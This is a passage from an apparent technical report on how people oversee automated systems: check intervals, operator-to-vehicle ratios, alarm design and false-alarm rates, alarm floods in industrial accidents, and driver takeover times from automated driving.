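People don't necessarily choose the best interval on their own. Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly disturbed signal and found that they tended to avoid long prediction intervals, even when the best strategy called for them. Predicting a signal differs from checking a machine, but the result is a reason to calculate intervals instead of leaving them to the operator's intuition.

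### How people divide their looks

An operator with several instruments can look at only one of them at a time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) studied how people divide their looks among instruments. John Senders had started from a theorem in communications engineering, which states that reconstructing a fluctuating signal from separate readings requires at least two readings for each cycle of its fastest component. Engineers call the frequency of that component the bandwidth, B, so an ideal observer looks 2B times a second. If the fastest cycle of an instrument's pointer takes ten seconds, the observer must look every five seconds. An observer who can also read the pointer's speed needs half as many looks.

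Senders tested this with five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks per second rose by 2.44 for each extra hertz of bandwidth, close to the theoretical 2. When five high-school students later watched six dials, it rose by only 0.61 per hertz. According to the fitted line, they looked at the slowest dial about every five seconds, more than three times as often as the theory required, and at the fastest about every two seconds, half as often as required. Senders suggested that people forgot where the slow pointers had been, and that remembering them took attention away from the fast ones.

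These samples are tiny, and hardly anyone repeated the work for decades. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, showed six dials to 86 students in seven 90-second videos while recording their eye movements. The overall pattern closely resembled Senders's findings. The recordings also showed that people did not look at fixed intervals, which 1960s equipment could not reveal. Whether they looked at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed. People came closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display.

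Checking an indicator again sooner after a worrying reading makes sense when a temperature is drifting toward its limit, but it works badly when a sensor has frozen at a normal value, because the operator sees no reason to look again soon. Eisma and colleagues propose making an indicator temporarily more conspicuous when the situation is dangerous but the pointer barely moves. This works only if something other than that indicator can detect the danger.

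Bandwidth theory suits instruments that fluctuate constantly. It gives little guidance for automation that runs perfectly for a year and then fails, because there is no regular movement to track. For those failures, the hazard window is a better basis for the check interval, though the sampling experiments still help predict which instruments a busy person will neglect.

### When is an operator complacent?

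Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an operator who looks exactly as often as is optimal will miss some signals, because someone with several things to watch is always looking away from most of them. The person in the example above, who checked every half hour, would miss 76% of failures while following the schedule perfectly. Moray and Inagaki objected that the word "complacency" serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

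*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to set a benchmark for how often an operator should look. It models optimal looking in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applies the model to data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The $120 calculation gives a similar answer within limits, since better reliability lowers the value of each look but doesn't change the best interval until looking stops being worthwhile. People with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency experiments suggest, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain by growing complacency.

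The result depends on the penalties that the modeller assigns to looking and to missing a fault. With different penalties, the same eye movements might count as complacent. This is a good reason for a standard to state and justify the required interval between looks in advance. Otherwise, an investigator will choose the benchmark after an accident, already knowing which instrument mattered.

### Unattended engine rooms

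Ship regulators mostly avoid relying on how often the crew checks the machinery. Under the US Coast Guard's *46 CFR Part 62*, which covers automated vital systems on ships, an engine room may run periodically unattended only if the machinery regulates and monitors itself. The automatic systems must be able to handle problems until the crew can act. In all sailing conditions, the ship must be as safe as it would be with engineers directly supervising the whole plant by hand.

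Before leaving, the engineer completes and logs a checklist confirming that the crew has done the daily maintenance, minimised fire and flooding hazards, and left the plant in a suitable state. While the room is empty, backup pumps and power sources take over automatically from any that fail, and the electrical plant must restore power within 30 seconds without using the emergency generator. All required alarms reach the engineers' accommodation, and those the bridge officer needs for safe navigation also reach the bridge.

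If nobody acknowledges an alarm at the engineering control centre within the time an engineer needs to get there from the machinery or the cabins, a separate alarm calls for assistance. This second alarm also goes off if the main alarm system loses its normal power supply, which partly answers Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm is broken.

Continuous automatic monitoring reduces T in the formula almost to zero for any fault that a sensor can detect. It doesn't reduce R, so an engineer who has to wake up and climb down several decks may still arrive too late. For flooding, the Coast Guard requires the designer to place the controls for certain sea valves so that the crew has time to use them with the ship fully loaded, counting the time for detection, the crew's response and the operation of the valve. An assessor can check this by calculating how quickly the water would rise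 and timing those steps.

The section on unattended machinery sets no such general time limit for other failures, and no maximum period for leaving the room empty. The rule also does not specify how many faults an attended crew would catch, so it is unclear how an assessor would establish that the arrangement is as safe as a fully attended plant. The Coast Guard relies partly on experience, accepting a smaller crew based on the system's reliability during an initial trial period and afterward. If the equipment proves unsafe or unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the Coast Guard will change the crewing to compensate. Other industries could copy this approach, because it allows a regulator to withdraw an operator's permission for reduced monitoring.

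### Vulnerable phases of flight

The time a pilot has to catch a fault before it becomes dangerous changes during a flight. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute covers its last 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, so a pilot who checks the altitude once a minute may not notice that the autopilot has failed to level off until the aircraft is well above its assigned altitude. In steady cruise, a small flight-path error usually takes much longer to become dangerous.

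The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, based its 2014 *Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* on this difference. The guide sorts parts of a flight by how vulnerable the aircraft is to a deviation and asks pilots to look more often when vulnerability is high, such as close to the ground or near a change of altitude or course. It also asks them to move other work, such as paperwork and briefings, to less vulnerable periods. US airline rules had long applied a cruder version of this idea by forbidding non-essential activities during taxi, take-off and landing, and during other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise.

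This uses limited attention better than demanding the same vigilance for ten hours. Airlines can also check whether pilots follow the guidance, since an instructor can see whether a pilot is typing into the flight computer during the last 1,000 feet of a climb. But the guidance is based largely on expert judgement and experience of incidents, and it does not establish how many more deviations a crew catches by following it.

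Phases are also a poor guide to failures of the automation itself. Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic in June 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later. The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so looking more often beforehand would not have solved their problem. Operators can safely look less often during cruise only if the failures that can happen then leave enough time to respond.

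### Sharing one person among several systems

Operators who supervise several vehicles, or several AI agents, face the same problem from the other side. Each machine needs only a little attention, and the employer wants to know how many machines one person can handle. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in 2003, and its usual formula is:

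fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run acceptably without help. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it running acceptably again. While one machine runs by itself for NT minutes, the person can attend to NT/IT others.

If a driverless vehicle needs three minutes of help every two hours, it runs alone for the other 117 minutes, so the fan-out, or the number of vehicles one operator can cover, is 117/3 + 1, or 40. This assumes that requests arrive in perfect rotation and that the operator switches instantly between vehicles and works the whole shift without a break. Forty is therefore a theoretical maximum, and too many vehicles to assign to one operator in practice.

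Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed in 2008 that estimates of the maximum number of drones one person can control can be too high if they leave out waiting times, including the time lost when the operator hasn't realised that a drone needs attention. In their simulation, adding waiting times lowered the estimates by up to 67%, mainly because of that loss of awareness. Estimated capacity fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only had to handle exceptions.

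A simple queue shows what happens when requests arrive at random. Senders and colleagues had already proposed in 1966 that queueing theory could describe demands on a person's attention, because instruments compete for one observer much as customers compete for one cashier. Twenty of these vehicles generate 60 minutes of work every two hours, so the operator is busy 50% of the time. In the standard model, requests come independently, the length of each job varies widely around three minutes, and the operator takes them in order. The chance that a request waits longer than t minutes is then:

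P(wait > t) = ρe^(−(μ − λ)t)

Here ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, λ is the number of requests per minute (1/6) and μ is the number the operator can finish per minute (1/3). For t = 2 this gives 0.5 × e^(−1/3), or about 36%.

| Vehicles per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests waiting over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 min | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 min | 36% |
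| 30 | 75% | 9 min | 63% |

An operator who is idle half the time can still keep more than a third of vehicles waiting over two minutes. The model slightly overestimates this share because it ignores the fact that a vehicle already waiting for help doesn't send another request. Correcting for that lowers the figure from 36% to about 32%. If every job took exactly three minutes, the average wait would be about half as long. But waits would be longer if the three minutes don't include the time an operator needs to understand each new situation. The model also assumes that operators work equally well at any workload. In a 2007 study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirecting simulated missiles performed worse once they were busy more than about 70% of the time.

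The ratio of operators to vehicles also doesn't reflect the effect of sharing a queue. Two operators who serve forty vehicles from one queue have the same ratio, 1 to 20, but only about 17% of requests wait over two minutes. With ten operators and 200 vehicles, about 1 request in 800 waits that long. A rule that fixes only the ratio would treat a small company with one operator on duty and a large control centre as equally safe.

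How long a vehicle can safely wait for an operator depends on its fallback state, the safest condition it can reach without help. A car stopped in a parking bay can wait ten minutes, but one blocking a fire station exit can't, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in midair.

### Ratios in current rules

Few regulators set a number, and the numbers they set vary widely. The FAA's rules for small drones, Part 107, forbid one person to pilot more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. The agency has granted waivers for light shows, where one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of drones. No pilot can monitor that many individually, so the shows depend on programmed paths, a closed area below and the ability to stop the whole performance. Their ratio is therefore almost no evidence of how many drones one person can monitor. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for flights beyond the pilot's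 sight that would place more responsibility on the operating company and allow one person to oversee several aircraft.

Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. With the demand assumed above, three taxis would keep an operator busy only 7.5% of the time. This ratio looks very cautious if operators just answer requests, but less so if the ministry expects them to watch the vehicles and notice trouble themselves. The guidelines don't derive the ratio from either assumption. A light workload also has a drawback, because a person with almost nothing to do is in the same position as Mackworth's volunteers.

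Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed companies to run vehicles with no responsible driver on board. Neither law sets a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. This flexibility makes sense, since a fixed ratio would be out of date as soon as the vehicles needed less help. But it also means that each company has to justify its own staffing. To judge that justification, the regulator needs data on how often vehicles request help and how long they wait for it.

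Public data of that kind is scarce. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the American robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. The company reported having about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures imply that assistants were busy between 30% and 80% of the time, which ranges from comfortable to well above the 70% mark. Cruise released both figures shortly after California suspended its permits to run cars without a driver, and it has since left the robotaxi business. The figures are also averages, so they don't show how busy assistants were at peak hours.

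Those hours matter most because one event can make many vehicles ask for help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals over a large area, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage had caused a surge in these requests and delays in answering them. If twenty cars ask one operator for help at once and each needs three minutes, the last one waits 57 minutes. The wait is just as long in a larger control centre with the same ratio if its whole fleet asks at once. A company seeking approval for a ratio should therefore have to show how long the last vehicle would wait in such a surge, and where it would be standing while it waited.

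## How should a system call the operator?

An alert is any signal by which a system calls for the operator's attention or action. It has to convey that someone must act, what is wrong, how urgent the problem is and what to do. An operator who has been watching throughout can fill in some of this from memory, but one who was asleep or busy with another machine depends on the alert for all of it. For example, if twenty cars request help at once with the same beep, their operator has to search through twenty camera views to find the car that is blocking a fire station exit.

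Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), asks in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to complete it before the situation escalates. The time needed for the response therefore determines where to set the alarm. If a tank fills by 1% of its capacity a minute and stopping the flow takes 12 minutes from the alarm, the alarm must sound before the tank is 88% full. An alarm at 95% would correctly indicate a high level, but too late for the operator to prevent an overflow.

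An alert that doesn't identify the problem can be fatal. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurisation control set to manual, and a horn sounded because the cabin air was getting too thin. The same horn was used on the ground to signal an unsafe take-off setting, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that warning, although they were already in the air. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

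The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) describes one accepted way to meet US rules for alerting airliner crews. It recommends that when a sound has several meanings, a light, message or vibration show which one applies. Text messages should give the system, the part and the condition, as in "HYD 2 FAIL", and should lead the crew to the right checklist. Windshear or nearby terrain leaves no time for a checklist, so a voice names the danger or gives a command such as "pull up". The FAA advises against starting a voice message with "don't", since a pilot who missed that word would hear the opposite instruction.

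The style of an alert also affects how fast people respond. In a simulator experiment reported in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, drivers took part in a virtual meeting while the car drove itself. They responded significantly faster to a takeover warning styled as an emergency than to one styled as a planned handover. But if designers style every alert as an emergency, the operator can't tell which alerts are real emergencies.

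### Priorities, colours and limits

Aviation, process plants and medicine have the most developed rules for ranking alerts. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US rule for airliners, ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know and how soon it must act. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, so a pilot looking out of the window still hears or feels something. Designers must limit the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts, because pilots who see those colours all the time may stop reacting to them.

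Refineries, chemical works and power stations follow three overlapping documents. The first is IEC 62682, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The second is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. The third is EEMUA 191, from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, and is now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). That edition adds material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

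ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm, which covers only conditions "requiring a timely response". A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm. Engineers usually base an alarm's priority on the severity of the consequences and the time available to prevent them.

The process industries also have the best-known limits on alarm rates. In a typical set from Emerson, which makes control systems, one operator should receive fewer than 12 alarms an hour on average, and the plant should act if the average exceeds 18. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

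Plants often miss these targets. In a student thesis, Hills compared alarm data from industry with the standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard figure. If that figure is 5%, then 25–30% of alarms had high priority, which makes the label much less useful for deciding what to do first.

An average alarm rate can also hide bad periods. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, below the limit of 18, but a timeline showed long periods in which the rate was unacceptable.

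The limits on alarm rates rest mostly on plant surveys and engineering judgement, and they suit operators whose main job is the control room. If each alarm takes three minutes, 12 an hour take 36 minutes and 18 take 54. A part-time monitor with other work to do probably needs a lower limit.

The standard IEC 60601-1-8 sets three priority levels for alarms on medical equipment, based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could begin. A condition that could kill within minutes has high priority, while one that could cause slow, minor discomfort has low priority or needs no alarm. The standard once offered short melodies to identify the type of problem, but nurses found them hard to learn and easy to confuse. A 2020 amendment introduced sounds that suggest the type of problem, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem.

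| | Airliners | Process plants | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Warning, caution, advisory | Usually three or four | High, medium, low |
| Colours, from most urgent | Red; amber or yellow; any except red or green | The plant sets its own code | Flashing red; flashing yellow; steady cyan or yellow |
| Sounds | Fewer than ten distinct tones, plus voice | The plant sets its own code | Bursts of ten pulses for high, three for medium, one or two (optional) for low |
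| Limit on alert rate | None | Target of under 12 an hour per operator | None |

The lack of a rate limit matters most in hospitals. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five American intensive care units for a month in 2013 and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two beds would hear about 16 an hour, which is above the process industry's target, and monitors are only one source of alarms. Regulators examine an airliner's alerting system before the aircraft enters service, which partly makes up for the missing limit. A hospital uses equipment from many makers, so a ward can have too many alarms even when every device complies with the standard.

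### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alerts

A system can stay well within a rate limit even if almost all its alerts are false. Alert precision, the share of alerts that are true, depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If one check in 10,000 coincides with a real event, a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate averages 0.99 true alerts and about 100 false ones per 10,000 checks. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 0.99/100.98, or just under 1%.

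If the detector checks once a minute, 10,000 checks take about a week. The operator gets about 14 false alerts a day and a true one about once a week. One detector uses only a twentieth of the process industry's target of 288 alarms a day. Twenty such detectors would reach the target, and almost all of their alerts would be false.

Raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change the precision. To make half the alerts true, the designer must cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. One way is to give an alert only when two detectors agree. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% and precision rises to about 50%, while the share of missed events rises from 1% to 2%. Much of the gain disappears if the same vibration or dirt can cause false alarms in both detectors. Another way is to wait until an abnormal reading has lasted a few seconds, which removes brief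 spikes but uses up part of the hazard window.

The FAA distinguishes false alerts, which are caused by a fault in the alerting system, from nuisance alerts, which occur when the system works as designed but the alert is unnecessary. A low-pressure alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped is a nuisance alert, and repairing the sensor won't prevent it because the sensor is working correctly. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes state-based alarming, in which software changes an alarm's threshold and priority according to whether the equipment is starting, running or stopped.

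### How people react to false alarms and misses

Operators soon learn how far they can trust an alarm. In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995, volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten people matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they ignored roughly half the alarms when half were false. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none. The experiment did not test a set in which only 1% of alarms were true, but if the pattern held, an operator would ignore nearly all of them.

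Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means continuing other work when no alert sounds. When a system misses events, people rely on it less and check the raw readings more often, so their other work suffers. When it gives false alarms, they comply less. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the effects of misses and false alarms on volunteers who tracked a target while an automated aid watched for system failures. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

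Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly if they had heard more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. Busy shifts might explain part of that, since they can both increase alarms and slow nurses down. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug safety alerts, though many of those decisions were probably correct.

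Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions at five American control centres in 2009. Almost half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. Controllers already have the traffic on their screens, so they can judge an alert in seconds, and many had acted before it sounded. An engineer in a cabin can't check an alert that quickly, so the hospital findings are probably a better guide to how the engineer would respond. However, the control centres also had a far lower false-alert rate than many hospitals, which may partly explain why controllers coped better.

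### When a miss would be catastrophic

Designers who guard against rare disasters often accept many false alerts. A simple cost-benefit calculation supports this, because a response is worthwhile if the precision of the alerts multiplied by the loss prevented is more than the response costs. If the precision is 1% and the loss is $1 million, any response that costs less than $10,000 is worthwhile, and waking an engineer costs far less than that.

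But this calculation assumes that the engineer keeps responding. Suppose a sensitive setting detects 99% of failures but 99% of its alerts are false, while a stricter setting detects 90% of failures and half its alerts are false. If operators act on 95% of the stricter setting's alerts, they catch 85.5% of failures. The sensitive setting does better only if they act on more than 86% of its alerts. If they act on only half, they catch 49.5% of failures. Making an alarm more sensitive to avoid a catastrophic miss can therefore make that miss more likely.

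More frequent alerts are easiest to justify when the response is quick and does little harm if the alert is false. Pilots train to climb at once when they hear a terrain warning, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, whereas shutting down a healthy engine does much more. Someone also has to measure whether people still respond after months of false alerts, because an assessor can't give safety credit for alerts that operators ignore. If even a hundred unnecessary responses would take little effort and do no harm, the designer should ask why the machine can't respond automatically.

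### Alerts that show likelihood

A graded alert gives the operator some idea of how likely it is to be true. Suppose the detector with about 100 false alerts for every true one can sort its alerts by the strength of the evidence. Of the false alerts, 98 have weak evidence and two have strong evidence. A real event produces a strong alert 80% of the time, a weak one 19% and none 1%. About 29% of strong alerts are then true, compared with about 0.2% of weak ones. The operator can respond to a strong alert immediately and look into a weak one at the next convenient moment.

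Experimental evidence supports graded alerts, but it comes mainly from laboratories. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found in 1988 that they could help people divide their attention between tasks without adding much to their workload. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alerts with ordinary on-off alerts in volunteers who also had a second task. People with graded alerts trusted the system more, followed its alerts more often and did better at both tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their response to both kinds of alert. It hurt their performance on the second task only if they had on-off alerts, presumably because they had to check more alerts.

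With graded alerts, nearly one real event in five in the example above produces only a weak alert. If the hazard window is shorter than the time the operator takes to attend to weak alerts, those events are effectively misses. A display that shows only likelihood, and not urgency, could also mislead people about what to do first. For example, a 10% chance of an engine fire deserves attention before a 100% chance that the cabin reading lights will fail.

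### Acknowledging, suppressing and escalating

An operator acknowledges an alarm by pressing a button, which usually silences it. The silence makes it easier to think, but the acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed the button. IEC therefore treats an acknowledged alarm and a return to normal as separate states. If the system stops calling after the acknowledgement, a fault can go unattended when the operator is distracted or falls asleep again.

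Suppressing an alarm stops it from calling the operator at all. IEC 62682 has separate provisions for alarms that an operator shelves temporarily, alarms on equipment that is out of service, and alarms that software suppresses in conditions the designer has specified. The FAA allows crews to silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying, but the control must not be so readily available that a pilot uses it by reflex, and the flight deck must clearly show that the alert is off. The FAA also rejects pulling circuit breakers as the main way to silence a false alert.

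Permanently suppressing nuisance alerts can also remove warnings that operators need. On Guam, the FAA had a system that warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low. Because it gave too many nuisance alerts, the FAA modified it in a way that switched it off over almost the whole area around the airport. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early at night and hit a hill, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the captain's approach and the crew's failure to monitor it, but also named the disabled warning system as a contributing factor.

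If nobody responds, the alert has to escalate. It can grow louder, call another person or move the machine to its fallback state. The US Coast Guard already requires ships with unattended engine rooms to have a second alarm that summons help when nobody acknowledges the first. The timer for that second alarm should ideally restart if someone silences the first alarm but the fault continues, for example if the temperature keeps rising. Warnings about the operator's inattention can escalate in the same way, but they require the system to assess the person as well as the machine.

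The system also has to escalate early enough for someone to act before a fault causes harm. If a fault could cause harm within ten minutes and an engineer needs six to reach the machine, the system can't wait five minutes before calling a second engineer.

### Alarm floods

A serious fault often sets off alarms in everything connected to it. The magazine Chemical Engineering defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten new alarms arrive within ten minutes. Operators may manage ten in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple, such as when a pump stops and they just have to start the spare. The magazine also reports that floods commonly bring hundreds of alarms every ten minutes for hours.

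On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and staff faced a barrage of alarms for the next five hours. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a part of the plant that could not drain. The liquid eventually overfilled a vessel in the system that carries waste gas to the flare. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The blast and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

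In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could hardly have read them all, let alone identified the important ones. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also attributes the accident to poor maintenance, a modification made without assessing its consequences, control screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms wouldn't have opened the stuck valve, but would have given the operators a better chance of finding it.

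Designers can reduce alarm floods by grouping alarms that have a common cause. When an aircraft engine stops, its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply stop too. The FAA suggests a single message for the engine shutdown instead of four or more. When separate faults, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, together call for a different procedure, one message should replace the individual ones so that the crew follows the right checklist. For industrial plants, NIH describes software that temporarily hides the alarms expected after a shutdown and shows only the most relevant ones.

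Such software could also hide an independent fault that looks like an expected consequence. The FAA therefore wants applicants to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or hidden alerts do not reduce safety. Those tests should include a second, unrelated fault during the flood. For part-time monitors, the tests should also start with the operator away from the screen, because someone who arrives three minutes into a flood has missed the first alarms, which often give the best clue to the cause.

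### Failures that raise no alert

Better priorities and fewer false alarms don't help with failures that the system can't detect. At the Buncefield oil depot north of London in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline was still filling the tank. The control room's display showed a steady level, so the gauge's alarms didn't sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was nearly full, but it didn't work because staff had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Siemens (2021), another maker of control systems, puts the loss at $1.6 billion and argues that a working gauge or switch could have prevented it.

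The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous few months, so people at the depot had good reason to distrust it. Comparing its reading with the flow in the pipeline could have revealed the fault, since the level in a tank can't stay constant while petrol flows in and none flows out. Software can make that comparison continuously. It can also raise an alarm when a sensor stops sending data, although this would not catch a gauge that keeps sending the same plausible number.

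Automation that has to interpret its surroundings can also fail silently even when its sensors work. In the Tempe crash, the test car's software did not recognise the danger in time. It sounded an alert to the operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a louder or clearer sound to have made a difference.

The FAA asks designers to assess what happens when a system and its alert fail together, including when a single fault disables both. Assessors in other industries can ask the same about every alert that a safety case relies on. They should consider the sensor, the software, the power supply and the link to the person, because an on-call engineer whose phone has no signal will miss an alarm just as they would if a gauge were broken.

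Human checks can catch some of the failures that alerts miss, but how many depends on the check interval. Suppose alerts cover 95% of dangerous failures and operators always respond in time. If the remaining 5% have the ten-minute hazard window from the earlier example, checks every half hour catch 24% of them, which raises the total only from 95% to 96.2%. If those failures instead take two days to become dangerous, the same checks could catch most of them, as long as the person looks at something other than the failed sensor. Fast, silent failures need an independent sensor, an automatic shutdown, or a change to the machine that makes them slower or less harmful.

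## How long does it take to step back in?

In experiments, drivers take just under three seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after a car signals them to take over. They can take more than half a minute to drive steadily again. A standard has to specify which of these times it uses, because that determines how early the automation must alert the person and whether a person can serve as the safeguard.

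### From noticing to steady control

| Stage | What a driver does | What a test can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears, sees or feels the request | The moment the driver stops typing or reading |
| Reorienting | Puts the phone down, looks up, moves hands and feet to the controls | First look at the road, hands on the wheel |
| Understanding | Works out where the traffic is and why the car is asking | Looks at the mirrors and speedometer |
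| Deciding | Chooses, for example, between braking and changing lane | Very little |
| Acting | Brakes or steers until the problem is over | First and last inputs of the manoeuvre |
| Stabilising | Settles into a normal speed and lane position | Swerving, compared with ordinary driving |

The stages overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) groups them into measurable periods. It is a technical report that defines concepts but sets no requirements. Take-over time runs from the request to the driver's first intervention. Intervention time covers the manoeuvre that deals with the problem. Both have to fit into the total time budget, which ends when the automation can no longer handle the situation. Control stabilisation time lasts until the person is driving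 about as well as in an ordinary car.

Many tests record when the driver's hands reach the wheel, because a sensor can detect it easily. This measure can count drivers as ready before they understand the situation or know how fast the car is going. In a 2016 simulator study by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who had been writing an email, reading or watching a video got their hands to the wheel about as quickly as undistracted drivers, but then steered worse. Vogelpohl and colleagues found in 2018 that 90% of distracted drivers had switched off the automation within about eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at the mirrors and speedometer.

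### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range comes from differences in what the experimenters asked drivers to do. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who had a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds.

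To isolate causes, the team compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | More than five studies |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | More than five studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | More than five studies |
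| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | More than five studies |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Age had no clear effect on takeover time. Drivers with a larger time budget take longer because they use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, not because they are less capable. A very fast takeover often means that the driver faced an emergency, so a carmaker that aims for the lowest average time could reward hurried takeovers.

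Real takeovers are probably slower than these figures suggest. Only five of the studies used a real car. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time. The owner of a reliable car, by contrast, may go months without a takeover request. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe time budget from their results, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

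### How well people drive afterward

Faster takeovers can be worse. In several experiments that Zhang's team reviewed, drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang's 2025 systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also associates longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

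Taking over is harder still when the automation fails without a takeover request. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe an experiment in which people experienced such a failure in two drives. In one drive they watched the road and read message signs above it. In the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task they took longer to take over, left their lane significantly more often, and looked erratically between the road and the dashboard.

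A test can measure the quality of a takeover as well as the time it takes. ISO describes a scale that trained observers use to score a video of the takeover, from 1 (perfect) to 10 (collision or loss of control). A standard could set a worst acceptable score, so that a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds but swerves into the next lane fails.

### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

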